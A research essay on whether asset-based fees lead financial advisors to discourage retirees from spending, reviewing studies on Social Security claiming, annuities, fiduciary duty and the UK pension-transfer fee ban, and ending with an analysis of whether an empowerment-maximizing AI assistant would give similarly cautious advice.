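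A second ThinkAdvisor article (2024) and NBC Los Angeles both report that brokers' clients claim earlier than clients of professionals who charge by the hour, but they differ on the details. ThinkAdvisor describes the two years as the gap between brokers' clients and the general population, and reports that clients of hourly professionals claim later. NBC Los Angeles reports that affluent households with any kind of professional claim earlier than those with none.

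This is the closest thing to a comparison of advisors by how they are paid, and it offers some support for the idea that advisors protect the money they manage. Clients of advisors who charge on assets did not claim later than other people, although they could often afford to wait. But the earliest claims came from clients of brokers, whose commissions don't rise with the balance each year. The conflict of interest isn't specific to asset-based fees, because a client who spends savings to delay claiming has less to invest, which could reduce a broker's sales.

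The clients may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with advice. A woman who sees an accountant may own a business and still be working at 67, and people who retire later tend to claim later. Blanchett and Fichtner acknowledge that their data can't show why people claimed when they did, though they think advisors' pay is probably part of the reason. An advisor may also recommend claiming early because of an honest mistake. Joe Elsasser, who runs a company that sells software for claiming decisions, told NBC Los Angeles that advice to claim early often comes from underestimating how long the client will live, or from the idea that she can invest the benefits.

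Claiming early is also different from underspending. It might reduce what retirees spend in their 80s, because it leaves more in the account but less guaranteed income later, and retirees spend pension income more readily than savings. However, the participants in Duffy and Li's experiment also claimed too early, and they had no advisors.

### Why so few advisors recommend annuities

Buying an annuity shrinks the client's account and therefore the advisor's fee. David Lau, whose firm helps fee-charging advisors use annuities, told InvestmentNews that people in the trade called recommending one "annuicide" because it killed the advisor's own business.

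Karolos Arapakis and Gal Wettstein's *Do Financial Professionals Recommend Annuities?* (Center for Retirement Research) uses a June 2023 survey of 400 financial professionals, each with more than 75 clients and over $30 million under management. About two-thirds had suggested an annuity to fewer than half of their retired clients. More than two-fifths had suggested one with guaranteed lifetime income to fewer than a quarter.

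About 76% of these professionals discussed with clients the chance of living to 95 or so, and over 90% were at least somewhat concerned that clients would use up their savings. An annuity is the most direct protection against that, so an advisor who has this concern but doesn't suggest one may be influenced by the fee.

But clients often turn down advice to buy an annuity. Only 40% of the professionals believed that most clients bought one after they suggested it, and an advisor who expects a refusal may stop suggesting them. Other advisors dislike the reputation of annuities. Colin Day, an advisor who spoke to InvestmentNews, avoided them for years because of the commissions and the sales dinners that went with them. He now recommends commission-free annuities to about 10% of his clients, and he thinks people with more than $2 million can usually manage without one.

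The published results don't separate the professionals by how they are paid. That comparison would be useful because an annuity sale earns a commission for some advisors but reduces the yearly fee for those who charge on assets. If advisors who charge on assets recommended annuities much less often than those on commission, pay would probably be part of the reason, though it still wouldn't be clear which group gave better advice.

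The professionals' main worry, shared by nearly all of them, was that clients would spend too much, which is a reason to recommend caution however they are paid. That worry may be reasonable for clients with modest savings but mistaken for those with several million dollars.

### A planner's advice to a hypothetical client

*The Quality of Financial Advice* (d'Astous, Gemmo and Michaud, 2022) describes an experiment that varied what advisors knew about their pay while keeping the client the same. Certified financial planners in Canada received descriptions of imaginary clients, and 1,044 of them completed the survey. One client, Suzie, is 70, rents her home, and has $350,000 in savings and a pension of $40,000 a year. She wants to spend at least $50,000 a year and asks what to do with her savings. The planners could recommend putting some or all of the money into an annuity, investing it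 in mutual funds, or buying segregated funds, which are investments sold by insurers with a guaranteed payment at death.

D'Astous and colleagues showed each planner two versions of the client, randomly changing her health, her family, the expected returns and other details between them. They sometimes added a note that selling mutual funds would contribute to the planner's pay. They chose at random who saw the note, so if it made planners more likely to recommend mutual funds, pay must have influenced them.

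The planners mostly responded to costs and benefits as economic theory would predict, but d'Astous and colleagues also report some less welcome influences in their summary of the results. In some areas, planners favoured products that they or their spouses owned, or that they had a licence to sell. For investment choices, they were more likely to recommend a product if the client asked about it, and the client's gender affected their advice even when it was irrelevant. The summary doesn't list pay, although it was one of the four biases the researchers set out to study. They would probably have listed it if the note had changed many planners' minds.

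This is modest evidence against the idea that pay strongly affects planners' advice. The planners earned nothing from Suzie, so a sentence about compensation may have had little effect on them. They also knew that researchers would read their answers. The note described payment for a sale, whereas an asset-based fee depends on whether the client's money stays with the advisor.

Suzie's spending was also fixed. She needed only $10,000 a year from her savings, or 2.9%, and planners could not tell her that she could afford more. A better test of the fee's effect would give her no spending target and have planners recommend how much she should withdraw each year. Half the planners would read that they earn 1% of her balance, and the other half that they receive a flat $3,500. If the planners paid a percentage consistently recommended smaller withdrawals, Suzie's preferences would be a much less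 plausible explanation.

### What advisors recommend and how many retirees hear it

When advisors do name a withdrawal rate, it is often higher than what retirees take. FA Magazine (2024) asked 376 advisors what they generally recommend to retired clients:

| Recommended withdrawal | Share of advisors |
|---|---|
| Start at 4% to 5%, then adjust for inflation | 36% |
| 3% to 4% in the first few years | 27% |
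| Adjust the rate every year | 28% |
| More than 5% a year | 3% |
| Other | 6% |

The most common advice is therefore about twice the 2.1% that Blanchett and Finke estimate for 65-year-old couples. A client with $1 million would withdraw $40,000 to $50,000 in the first year instead of $21,000. The advised rate is also above Morningstar's safe starting rate of 3.9%, before counting the advisor's fee. One advisor in the survey, Ryan Williamson, said he encourages clients to travel early in retirement, while they are physically able. Spending at that stage reduces an advisor's later fees the most.

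These answers suggest that most advisors don't tell clients to spend as little as possible. But the magazine asked advisors what they generally recommend, and their clients may withdraw a different amount. Two advisors who tell clients that 4% is safe would give the same answer, even if one asks why a client withdraws only 2% and the other says nothing.

Many retirees don't have an advisor who could influence their spending. In a 2026 survey by the investment company Schroders, 68% of American retirees were not currently working with one (Journal of Accountancy, *Most retirees worry about savings — but few use financial advisers*). Other surveys seem to show much wider use. *Financial Advisors and Retirees' Risk-Taking* (Cole, Meeuwis and colleagues, 2025) reports that over half of US households with money to invest get advice of some kind around retirement. *What Stock Allocations Do Advisors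 Recommend* (Aubry and Yin, 2025) reports that 75% of the retirees in a survey of people with at least $100,000 to invest had worked with an advisor.

Most of the gap probably comes from whom the researchers asked and what they asked. Schroders asked about current advisors. A woman who paid a planner for two meetings when she retired at 65 would, at 78, count among both the 75% who have ever used one and the 68% who have no current advisor. Use of advice peaks at about 65, and advice of some kind can include a conversation with an accountant or a banker. People with money to invest are also more likely to seek help.

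An advisor paid on assets earns nothing from former clients, so current relationships matter most in judging the fee's effect. Schroders' figure is therefore the most useful one for retirees as a whole. The share with an advisor is probably higher among retirees with substantial savings, who have the most room to underspend.

Advisors paid on assets can lower average spending only through the retirees who use them, which limits their possible effect. Suppose retirees without advisors withdraw 3% of their savings a year, and advisors paid on assets persuade their clients to withdraw a fifth less, or 2.4%. If a third of retirees have such an advisor, the average withdrawal rate for all retirees falls only to 2.8%. These advisors could therefore seriously harm some clients and still explain little of the slow spending in national surveys. The laboratory participants who held on to their savings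 had no advisor, which also suggests that slow spending has other causes.

### How much advisors influence their clients

Advisors can still have a large effect on the clients they have. Cole and colleagues show this with records of every transaction from 1999 to 2012 for more than 37,000 advised retirees at two Canadian firms. The retirees were 74 on average. Their advisors sold them mutual funds, and they paid an average of 2.20% a year, including the cost of running the funds.

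The share of these retirees' money in stocks fell gradually from about 70% at age 65 to 55% at 85, but it stayed roughly 40 percentage points higher than for retirees without advisors. It was also well above the share in typical target-date funds, which automatically move money out of stocks as investors age.

Cole and colleagues tested whether clients or their advisors accounted for differences between portfolios. Age, income, wealth, financial knowledge and similar traits explained only 7% of the variation in how much clients held in stocks. Adding the advisor's identity raised the figure to 36%. Two clients with similar finances could therefore hold very different portfolios because they had different advisors.

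People who like risk might choose advisors who like it too. To allow for this, Cole and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisors because the old one retired, died or left the business. In this group, client traits alone explained 11% of the variation, and client traits and the advisor together explained 46%. These clients had not asked for the change, so this is better evidence that the advisor influenced the portfolio.

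These results concern investment risk, not withdrawals. A retiree can keep 70% of her savings in stocks and withdraw 6% a year, or keep 20% in stocks and withdraw almost nothing. They make it plausible that advisors could also influence spending, but clients may accept advice about funds more readily than advice about how to live.

The same records might help show whether advisors have much influence on how much their clients withdraw. If a client's advisor dies and the new advisor's other clients withdraw much more, a researcher could check whether that client starts to withdraw more too. This could isolate the effect of the fee only if the old and new advisors charged in different ways. The researcher would also need to separate voluntary withdrawals from the yearly minimum that Canadian law requires.

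### Evidence that advisors believe their own advice

An advisor might recommend stocks because stock funds pay higher commissions, or because she thinks stocks are good for her clients. Cole and colleagues tested these explanations by looking at how retired advisors invest their own money. Retired advisors no longer have clients to impress or commissions to earn, so if they had recommended stocks only for the money, they should hold fewer themselves. They kept about the same share of their portfolios in stocks as clients of the same age, even after adjusting for income, wealth and financial knowledge.

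An earlier study by Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero, *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found something similar among working advisors in Canada. According to Aubry and Yin's summary, these advisors traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive funds and diversified too little. They made the same mistakes with their own savings as with their clients', earned similar returns, and kept investing this way after leaving the industry. This suggests that they believed in their advice, since someone who recommends an expensive fund only for the commission has no reason to keep buying it after she stops selling it.

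Cole and colleagues also argue that advisors don't use their clients' trust to charge more. Clients who have been with an advisor longer hold more stocks and pay slightly higher percentage fees, but the fee difference reverses after adjusting for the share in stocks. But if an advisor moved clients from bond funds to more expensive stock funds to raise fees, this adjustment would hide it. The evidence from retired advisors' own portfolios is stronger.

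Advice can also be sincere and useful. Cole and colleagues suggest that many people without advisors are too pessimistic about stocks, and that a trusted advisor gives them the confidence to invest in them and earn higher returns. They estimate that this benefit could be worth a fee of 0.6% to 1.5% a year, depending on whether they value it using historical returns or the client's pessimistic expectations. Higher returns let a client spend more, but she won't benefit much from them if she never increases her spending.

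### Evidence that pay predicts advice

Aubry and Yin reached a less reassuring result in the United States. In mid-2024, 400 advisors each recommended a stock allocation for an imaginary couple. Both spouses are 65 and retired, with $350,000 to invest, a $500,000 house, and $2,000 a month from Social Security. They are willing to take moderate risk, want to spend $4,500 a month, and don't plan to leave an inheritance.

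The advisors recommended 48% in stocks on average, but their answers varied widely. Advisors who earned a larger share of their income from asset-based fees recommended more stocks. Advisors' stated views on how risky stocks are, and on how much more stocks will earn than bonds, made no detectable difference. Working for a registered investment advisory firm, which has a broader legal duty to act in clients' interests than a broker does, made no detectable difference either.

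When Aubry and Yin described the couple as unwilling to take much risk, the average recommended share in stocks fell to 30%. Advisors who depended more on asset-based fees lowered their recommendations by less. Stocks usually grow faster than bonds, so we would expect this pattern if the fee affected advice.

Advisors' pay may predict their advice without causing it. An advisor who believes strongly in long-term investing may choose to work for a firm that charges on assets, while one who cares more about guaranteed income may choose to sell annuities. Two survey questions about risk and returns may not capture such beliefs. Aubry and Yin found that advisors who often try to cover essential expenses with guaranteed income recommend fewer stocks, which suggests that an advisor's general approach matters.

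The recommendations weren't obviously bad, either. The averages of 48% and 30% in stocks are close to the 48% and 32% in Morningstar's standard portfolios for moderate and cautious investors of that age, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *What Stock Allocations Do Advisors Suggest and Does It Impact Clients?* In the companion survey of investors, a third of those who worked with an advisor said doing so had changed their appetite for risk, and 20% said it had made them more willing to take risks. Jackson National Life, which paid for the research, sells annuities and may prefer people to worry about advisors who charge on assets, but the finding about advisors' pay also fits ordinary economic reasoning.

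The imaginary couple is also a poor test of underspending. Social Security covers $2,000 of their $4,500 a month, so they would have to withdraw $30,000 a year, or 8.6% of their savings. Even if their investments earned a steady 3% above inflation, the money would last only about fourteen years. A good advisor would probably tell them to spend less or make use of the house. The published results cover only advice on what the couple should own, so they don't show whether advisors who charge on assets would have recommended larger spending cuts than other advisors.

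### How a business can reward sincere beliefs

The Canadian finding that advisors invest their own money as they advise clients to seems to conflict with the American finding that advisors' pay predicts what they recommend. Both can be true if advisors who honestly believe in holding on to money tend to do better in the business than those who honestly believe in spending it. Pay could then predict recommendations even if advisors don't calculate what each one will earn them.

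Research on what makes advisors successful suggests how this could happen. In *Beyond Performance*, Previtero and Xing (2025) studied more than 3,000 Canadian advisors and their 500,000 clients, using data from the same two firms. Advisors earned more revenue when they had more clients, and when their clients had more kinds of account, such as retirement and college savings plans, but not when their investments performed well. The most successful advisors kept their clients longer and earned most of their revenue from long-standing clients who kept adding money. Over time, these additions increased the amount an advisor managed for a client more than investment returns did.

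Previtero and Xing see this as a sign that clients value help with planning, and many of the clients probably did need to save more. Reuter (2026), in *Discussion of Beyond Performance*, replies that higher fees could also reflect conflicts of interest. He points out that the value of advice depends on what clients would have done without it, which is hard to know. He also notes that the data show what clients pay but not how much of it goes to the advisor, and that advisors who were better at managing their own investments earned less revenue.

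Under either interpretation, advisors succeed when clients add money and stay. A retiree who withdraws steadily does the opposite. About 1.1% of the advisors with the most money under management leave the business each year, compared with 6.1% of all advisors.

Suppose 100 people become advisors. Fifty sincerely believe that clients should enjoy their savings while they are healthy, and fifty sincerely believe that clients should preserve them. The second group's clients leave more in their accounts, so those advisors earn more and only 3% of them quit each year, compared with 9% of the first group. After ten years, about 37 of the second group and 19 of the first remain. Two-thirds of the remaining advisors favour preserving savings, although nobody has changed their mind or given advice they didn't believe. If the second group also trains new advisors, the imbalance may grow.

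Experience could have a similar effect on an individual advisor. An advisor whose client runs out of money at 84 will hear about it, and may remember it for the rest of her career. If another client dies at 84 with $900,000, having never taken the trips she wanted to take, her children may thank the advisor for looking after the money. The advisor would learn to fear overspending much more than underspending, even if both clients had received poor advice.

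Retired advisors' portfolios are good evidence that advisors don't deliberately recommend to clients what they would never do themselves. But the portfolios can't rule out that being paid on assets leads advisors to hold back their clients' spending. An advisor who has spent thirty years in a business that rewards growing accounts may still hold the beliefs she learned there when she retires. Her own portfolio would then match her clients' whether or not those beliefs were correct.

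This would still be accumulation bias, because the advice would have been different if advisors' success hadn't depended on the balance. But no one has shown that this process affects advice on withdrawals, and the magazine survey gives some reason to doubt that it has gone very far. If the business had selected strongly for advisors who oppose spending, it would be surprising for them to recommend withdrawals of 4% to 5%.

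Retired advisors' spending would be better evidence than their investments of whether they believed their own advice. The Canadian records include the personal portfolios of more than 2,000 advisors, some of whom have retired. If they withdraw money much faster than clients with similar savings, they may not have believed in the caution they recommended. If they withdraw just as slowly, they probably did believe in it, though that belief could still have come from working in the business.

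A change in how advisors are paid could help show whether they discourage withdrawals to protect their fees or because they believe it is good advice. An advisor who does it because each withdrawal reduces her fee should stop soon after she moves to a flat fee. One who believes that retirees should preserve their savings would probably keep saying so, and advice across the profession would change only gradually, as people with different views joined and succeeded.

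## Do changes in pay or rules alter what happens?

No published study appears to have followed retirees' withdrawals while their advisors switched from a percentage fee to a flat one. The evidence is better on related questions, such as which annuities advisors sell, how many clients they advise to give up a pension, and how much people withdraw when the law requires it. Changes in pay and rules seem to have altered behaviour in these cases, but it is harder to tell whether clients ended up better off.

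### Flat and hourly fees

Suppose the 70-year-old woman with $1,000,000 pays her advisor a flat $10,000 a year instead of 1% of her balance. While her money lasts, the advisor earns the same whether she spends $30,000 or $55,000 a year, and no longer stands to gain $105,000 if she spends less.

However, this flat fee costs her more if she spends. A percentage fee shrinks with the balance, so if she spent $55,000 a year, it would average about $5,400 a year over 25 years. With a flat fee of $10,000 a year and the same 4% return, she would run out of money in the 23rd year. Once she has $200,000 left, the flat fee is 5% of her savings, and she might dismiss the advisor just as she gets old enough to need more help. An advisor who wants to avoid being dismissed still has some reason to keep her balance up. That reason is stronger if the firm sets its flat fees according to each client's wealth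 and revises them every few years.

When advisors charge by the hour, their pay doesn't depend on the client's balance, but they earn money only when the client asks for help. A retiree who spends too little has no unpaid bills and may see no reason to make an appointment. An hourly advisor can also earn more by making a client's finances look complicated. In the data on Social Security, clients of professionals who charge by the hour claimed benefits later than brokers' clients. This is consistent with pay affecting advice, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

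### Charging a yearly fee on annuities

An advisor who charges a percentage of assets loses income when a client buys an annuity, while an advisor who sells the annuity on commission may earn 6% of its price. Blanchett and Finke argue in *Fees vs Commissions with Annuities* that the commission is less expensive than it looks, because a client pays it once but pays a 1% fee every year. They calculate the one-time charge that would leave a retiree as well off as the yearly fee.

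Suppose she has $100,000, earns 6% a year and withdraws $5,000. The fee cuts her return to 5%, which just covers the withdrawal, so her balance stays at $100,000 and she pays about $1,000 in fees each year. At 6% interest, thirty years of those fees are worth about $13,800 today. If she had paid $13,800 at the start and nothing afterwards, she could have withdrawn the same amount and still finished with $100,000. The yearly fee therefore costs her as much as a 13.8% commission. Here are the equivalent commissions for other thirty-year retirements:

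| Yearly return | Withdrawing $5,000 | Withdrawing $6,000 | Withdrawing $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.3% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| 6% | 13.8% | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 12.5% |

All of these are above 6%, though a client who withdraws more pays less. But the comparison covers only the advisor's pay. The yearly fee may also cover decades of tax and investment help, and an insurer that pays a commission has to recover it from its customers. The paper's example is a variable annuity, whose value depends on the funds the buyer chooses, and those funds have their own charges. In the sales studied in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019), the main yearly charge on variable annuities averaged about 1.09%, before fund charges.

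A 1% annual fee takes six years to bring in as much as a 6% commission, so the commission appeals most to an advisor who needs money soon or doesn't expect to keep the client for long.

Some insurers now sell annuities without a commission, so that advisors can charge their usual yearly fee instead. Pechter (2017), in *Anecdotal Evidence*, describes how a US Labor Department rule encouraged these products. The rule required advisors who earned commissions on annuities for retirement savers to pledge in writing to act only in the client's interest. Insurers expected many of them to switch to yearly fees instead, and created no-commission versions of the fixed indexed annuity, which protects buyers from losses and pays a return linked to a stock index. (A court struck the rule down in 2018.)

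Without a commission, the insurer can offer buyers a better return. But Pechter expected advisors' fees of 1% to 1.5% a year to use up most or all of the improvement. On a $300,000 annuity, removing a 5% commission saves $15,000, and a 1% annual fee adds up to that much in five years. Pechter suggested that advisors charge 0.5%, which would take ten years to reach the same amount.

A yearly fee on the annuity removes the penalty for recommending it, since $300,000 earns the advisor $3,000 a year whether or not the client moves it into the annuity. But the advisor still earns more if the client leaves the money in the annuity, because withdrawing $20,000 a year would probably reduce its value and therefore the fee. The simplest annuities turn a lump sum into income immediately and leave no balance to charge a fee on. Advisors therefore still have a reason to prefer annuities that build up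 a balance, although immediate income might be more helpful to a retiree who can't bring herself to spend her savings.

### Disclosure and fiduciary duty

US investment advisors must tell clients how they charge and what conflicts of interest their fees create. In the wording COMPLY quotes for asset-based fees, the firm admits it may have an incentive to encourage the client to add to her account. This could help a client whose advisor wants her to move workplace savings into the account, but it is less helpful to one who spends too little, because it doesn't mention withdrawals. Even with a fuller warning, she would have to guess what an advisor without the conflict would recommend. An advisor who believes in caution could disclose the conflict and give her the same advice as before.

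A fiduciary duty goes further than disclosure. When Bhattacharya and colleagues did their research, investment advisors throughout the United States owed this duty, but national rules only required brokers to recommend suitable products. The researchers counted 25 states whose courts had also imposed a fiduciary duty on brokers and 12 whose courts had not.

Bhattacharya and colleagues compared annuity sales in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders between these states. They had records of about 22,800 contracts that 4,016 advisors sold for one large company from 2013 to 2015. Investment advisors were the comparison group because they owed the duty on both sides. If people on one side of the border liked different annuities, investment advisors' sales should have differed too.

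Variable annuities' share of brokers' sales was 8.5 percentage points lower in counties where brokers owed a fiduciary duty. For investment advisors, the share was 2.3 points higher in those counties, which could easily be due to chance. The gap of about 11 points between these two results is one estimate of the duty's effect. Brokers with the duty sold more fixed indexed annuities instead. Neither product is better for everyone, but variable annuities have a reputation for high fees and low returns.

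Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimate in the published version of their study that the duty raises risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or about $750 a year on a $300,000 annuity. The benefit may depend on how well buyers invest. In the 2019 version, the duty raised the yearly return on variable annuities by about half a percentage point for buyers who chose the best investments available to them, though this result was only weakly significant. It made no detectable difference for buyers who spread their money evenly.

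The duty also reduced the entry of brokerage firms by 16%. In one draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues reported that total sales volume did not fall, but the published abstract omits this claim. Much of the shift away from variable annuities seems to come from changes in which firms do business in a state. In the 2019 version, the effect fell from 11 points to about 4 when advisors were compared within the same firm, and it was no longer statistically significant. A rule can therefore change the advice clients receive partly by changing which firms are in the business, even if few advisors change their minds.

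The study is good evidence that legal duties affect what clients buy, but it has little bearing on accumulation bias. It covers sales rather than withdrawals, and advisors who charge on assets already owed the duty. The 2019 version states that advisors who accept only fees have no incentive to violate the duty, which overlooks that asset-based fees pay them more when clients leave money unspent.

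A stricter duty might even make advisors more cautious about recommending that clients spend. Clients can sue to recover losses from bad advice, and running out of money is an obvious loss, while spending too little leaves the client with a larger balance.

### Britain's ban on contingent charging

Many people in Britain have a defined benefit pension from an employer, which they can exchange for money in an invested pension account. If the pension is worth more than £30,000, they must take advice first. Until 2020, many advisors used contingent charging, collecting a fee only if the client went ahead with the exchange. If the client kept her guaranteed income, the advisor also had no money to manage, as with annuities in the United States.

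The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, found that advisers recommended a transfer to 69% of clients between April 2015 and September 2018, although it believed that most would have been better off keeping their pensions. Ellis reports in *FCA delays decision on DB transfer contingent charging ban* that the FCA held back from banning contingent charging in 2018, when its initial analysis did not identify the practice as the main problem. From October 2020, it required firms to charge the same whether or not the client transferred, with exceptions for people in serious ill health or financial difficulty. It also allowed firms to offer "abridged advice", a shorter service in which the adviser can recommend keeping the pension or give no clear answer, but cannot recommend a transfer.

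Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025), in *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, evaluated the changes for the FCA. Their yearly figures show a rapidly shrinking market (the last column but one is calculated from the two before it):

| Year to March | People advised | Transfers | Transfers per 100 people advised | Specialist advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 58,956 | 32,452 | 55 | 3,614 |
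| 2021 | 40,701 | 25,126 | 62 | 3,596 |
| 2022 | 36,216 | 22,434 | 62 | 2,926 |
| 2023 | 23,549 | 13,765 | 58 | 2,357 |
| 2024 | 9,239 | 3,981 | 43 | 1,646 |

Transfers fell after the ban, but for the first two years a larger share of the people who took advice transferred. Bridger and colleagues also found that among people who received full advice, the share recommended to transfer rose at first and stayed higher than before. That share could have risen even if the advice got no worse, because some people now decided to keep their pensions after abridged advice and never reached full advice. Suppose 100 people ask about a transfer, all get full advice, and 55 transfer. Under the new rules, 30 of them keep their pensions after abridged advice, and the other 70 get full advice, of whom 43 transfer. Transfers have fallen, but the rate among people with full advice has risen from 55% to 61%.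 When Bridger and colleagues also counted people whose abridged advice was to keep their pensions, the share recommended to transfer stayed level at first and later fell.

The ban can't account for the whole decline. Rising interest rates on government bonds from late 2021 reduced the sums pension schemes offered, which made transfers less attractive. The pandemic also disrupted the market, and the typical firm's insurance premium roughly doubled in real terms between early 2019 and late 2022. To isolate the ban's effect, Bridger and colleagues compared firms that had used contingent charging with firms that had not. They estimate that the ban removed about 129 firms from the market in the first year after its announcement and about 195 by September 2022, though they found no significant effect in some of their other tests.

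The FCA had expected fees to fall by £2,500 to £3,500 for people who transferred. Instead, the average fee for people advised to transfer rose from about £6,900 just before the ban to £7,100 two years later, though it fell after inflation. Before the ban, many people advised against transferring paid nothing, because the fees of those who transferred covered the cost. After the ban, the average fee for full advice in this group peaked at around £4,000. Abridged advice averaged £600 to £900 and was often free.

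Steven Cameron of Aegon, a pension provider, objected in Money Age's *FCA confirms contingent charging ban* that some people could no longer afford to find out whether a transfer would suit them, even though the law still required them to take advice. Aegon has a commercial interest in pension transfers, but the rise in fees for people who don't transfer supports his point.

The evaluation didn't measure whether advice had become more suitable, because the FCA judged that collecting the data would be too costly. A May 2024 survey included only 218 people who had transferred. Far more of them were satisfied with their choice than dissatisfied, but someone who gives up a lifelong income may not regret it until her savings run low. *The Market for Conflicted Advice* (Chang and Szydlowski, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that banning conflicted fees helps customers. In its model, advisors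 compete for customers through the information they provide. A ban improves this information but leaves customers no better off, whereas financial education for the least informed customers benefits everyone.

The ban also left a larger conflict in place, because an advisor can earn a yearly fee for managing the client's money only if the client transfers. Before the ban, the FCA assumed a typical contingent fee of 2%, or £7,000 on a £350,000 transfer. A yearly fee of 1% on the same transfer brings in £3,500, so it matches the banned fee after two years and may continue for another twenty or more. The FCA tried to reduce this conflict by making firms consider the client's workplace pension, which often needs no continuing advice. The share of transferring clients who agreed to pay for continuing advice fell from about 75% to between 60% and 66%.

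The FCA blames the poor recommendations partly on advisors' pay and partly on their behavioural biases. Banning one kind of payment would not remove those biases.

### Withdrawals that the law requires

In the United States, required minimum distributions apply to retirees with tax-deferred accounts, whether or not they have an advisor. The minimum for each year is the account balance at the end of the previous year divided by a number from an official table. At 75 the number is 24.6, so a retiree with $500,000 must withdraw about $20,300. At 85 it is 16, so the same balance would require $31,250. The purpose is to collect tax that she put off while saving, not to make her spend.

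*Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings* concludes that requiring withdrawals from retirement accounts does increase spending. Blanchett and Finke estimate that couples spend 2.0% of their retirement accounts a year at 65 and 3.8% at 80. For savings outside these accounts, which the rule doesn't cover, the rate rises only from 2.1% to 3.3%. But these figures come from straight lines fitted across all ages, so they can't show whether spending jumped when withdrawals became compulsory. The lines cross at about 68, whereas the rule mostly took effect at 70½ in the years the study covers. The estimates for individual ages are too erratic to show a jump either. For example, single people's spending from retirement accounts appears to drop from 10.7% at 65 to 1.2% at 67.

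A better test came when Congress suspended the required minimum distribution rule for 2009, after the financial crisis. Jeffrey Brown, James Poterba and David Richardson studied the suspension in *Do Required Minimum Distribution Rules Matter?* (2017), using records from TIAA. About a third of the people affected stopped taking withdrawals that year. The rule therefore makes a substantial minority withdraw money they would otherwise leave in the account.

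The study measured withdrawals rather than spending, so it doesn't show whether retirees spend the money they take out. Someone who can stop her withdrawals for a year probably has something else to live on, which suggests that in other years she moves at least some of the money into another account. Some of those who stopped may also have cut back because the crash had frightened them. Those who continued may have needed the money, or may never have changed their standing instructions.

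The rule can also mislead people who treat the legal minimum as a recommendation. A healthy 75-year-old who wants to travel might reasonably withdraw much more than $20,300 now and less at 85, but the official table requires a larger share every year. Congress is raising the starting age to 75 by 2033, so future retirees won't have to withdraw anything in their early 70s, when many are best able to enjoy the money.

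### Raises and cuts agreed in advance

An advisor and client can set their own rules for spending. Suppose the woman with $1,000,000 starts by withdrawing $50,000 a year, or 5%. They agree that she will raise her withdrawals by 10% if they fall below 4% of the balance and cut them by 10% if they rise above 6%. Ignoring inflation, if her account grows to $1,300,000, the $50,000 is 3.8% of the balance, so she raises her withdrawals to $55,000. If the account falls to $800,000, the $50,000 is 6.25%, so she cuts them to $45,000.

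Unlike the 4% rule, a preset plan automatically raises a retiree's spending after a good market, so an advisor who wanted her to spend less would have to persuade her not to take the raise. She also knows how large each cut will be, which may reassure her more than hearing that she has a 90% chance of not running out of money.

The evidence for such plans comes mainly from simulations, including Morningstar's finding that flexible spending allows a starting withdrawal rate of up to 5.7%. Simulated retirees spend whatever the plan allows, but a real retiree may leave the extra money in a checking account when the plan lets her spend more. Cuts can also be painful for someone whose withdrawals pay for rent and food.

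The plan's effect also depends on who chooses the numbers. Suppose the advisor suggests starting at $30,000, with a raise if spending falls below 2.4% of the portfolio and a cut if it goes above 3.6%. The same growth to $1,300,000 then lifts her spending only to $33,000. She could follow this plan and still spend far less than she can afford. In the earlier example of a 25-year retirement with a 1% fee, each extra $1,000 of yearly spending cost the advisor about $4,200. A plan that starts $5,000 a year higher would cost the advisor about $21,000, so the advisor has a reason to suggest low numbers.

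## Would an AI assistant that maximizes empowerment behave like the advisor?

An assistant that aimed only to keep as many options as possible open for tomorrow would advise a retiree never to spend anything, which goes further than any human advisor described so far. The published versions of the objective are more complicated, and whether they lead to the same advice depends mainly on how they treat goals the person has already reached and how they weigh the future. These predictions come from the definitions, and experiments with such assistants have not tested them.

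### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

An assistant that guesses a person's goal can do harm when it guesses wrong. Du and colleagues showed this with a simulated person on a grid, trapped by blocks too heavy for her to move. A robot could move the blocks but didn't know where she wanted to go. In one set of trials, four blocks surrounded her in the middle of the grid. A robot that tried to infer her goal, treating every space as a possibility, got her there only half the time. Sometimes it put a block on the space she was trying to reach. She then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information, and nothing further happened.

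A robot that maximized her empowerment succeeded in every trial, but she took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when a robot inferred her goal from a correct list of two possible goals.

The formal definition of empowerment at a state s of the world is

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions the person might take, S is the state of the world after them, and I measures how much information the actions carry about that state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If the result of every action is certain, E(s) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach, so four outcomes give log2(4) = 2 bits and a single outcome gives 0 bits.

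The formula counts only what can still happen after s, so a goal already reached adds nothing. On the grid, empowerment is highest in the centre and lowest in the corners, so a person whose goal was in a corner would lower the robot's score by reaching it. This did no visible harm in the trials, because the robot could only move blocks, and clearing a path raised the score.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures the influence a person's actions actually have and adds it up over time, with later steps counting for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The paper proves that for a far-sighted assistant, a higher total guarantees a higher minimum for what people achieve on average. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and that a person with unlimited time can reach any state. These assumptions don't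 fit a retiree well. A woman of 85 who has spent her savings can't go back to being 70 with a million dollars. The paper also warns that empowerment may conflict with goals that reduce a person's options, and gives the example of a family that has a child and then has fewer choices about where to go on holiday.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of outcomes. For each goal a person might have, their assistant estimates the chance V that she would reach it if she wanted to. It squares these chances and adds them up, and her power is the logarithm of the total:

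power = log2(sum of V²)

If she can be sure of reaching any one of k goals, this is log2(k), as before. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. Two certain outcomes add up to 2, while four outcomes with a 50% chance each add up to only 1.

In this version, V covers only what happens from the next step onwards, and a goal can't be something that stays true once she has reached it, so a goal she has already reached still counts for nothing. Heitzig and Potham changed this in their 2026 paper, where a goal that holds now counts as 1 and a goal she could reach later counts as its probability, discounted by γ for each step of delay. Their model also ends at some point, and any goal she hasn't reached by then counts as zero. In an appendix, they suggest that the weight on a person's later years could depend on her life expectancy.

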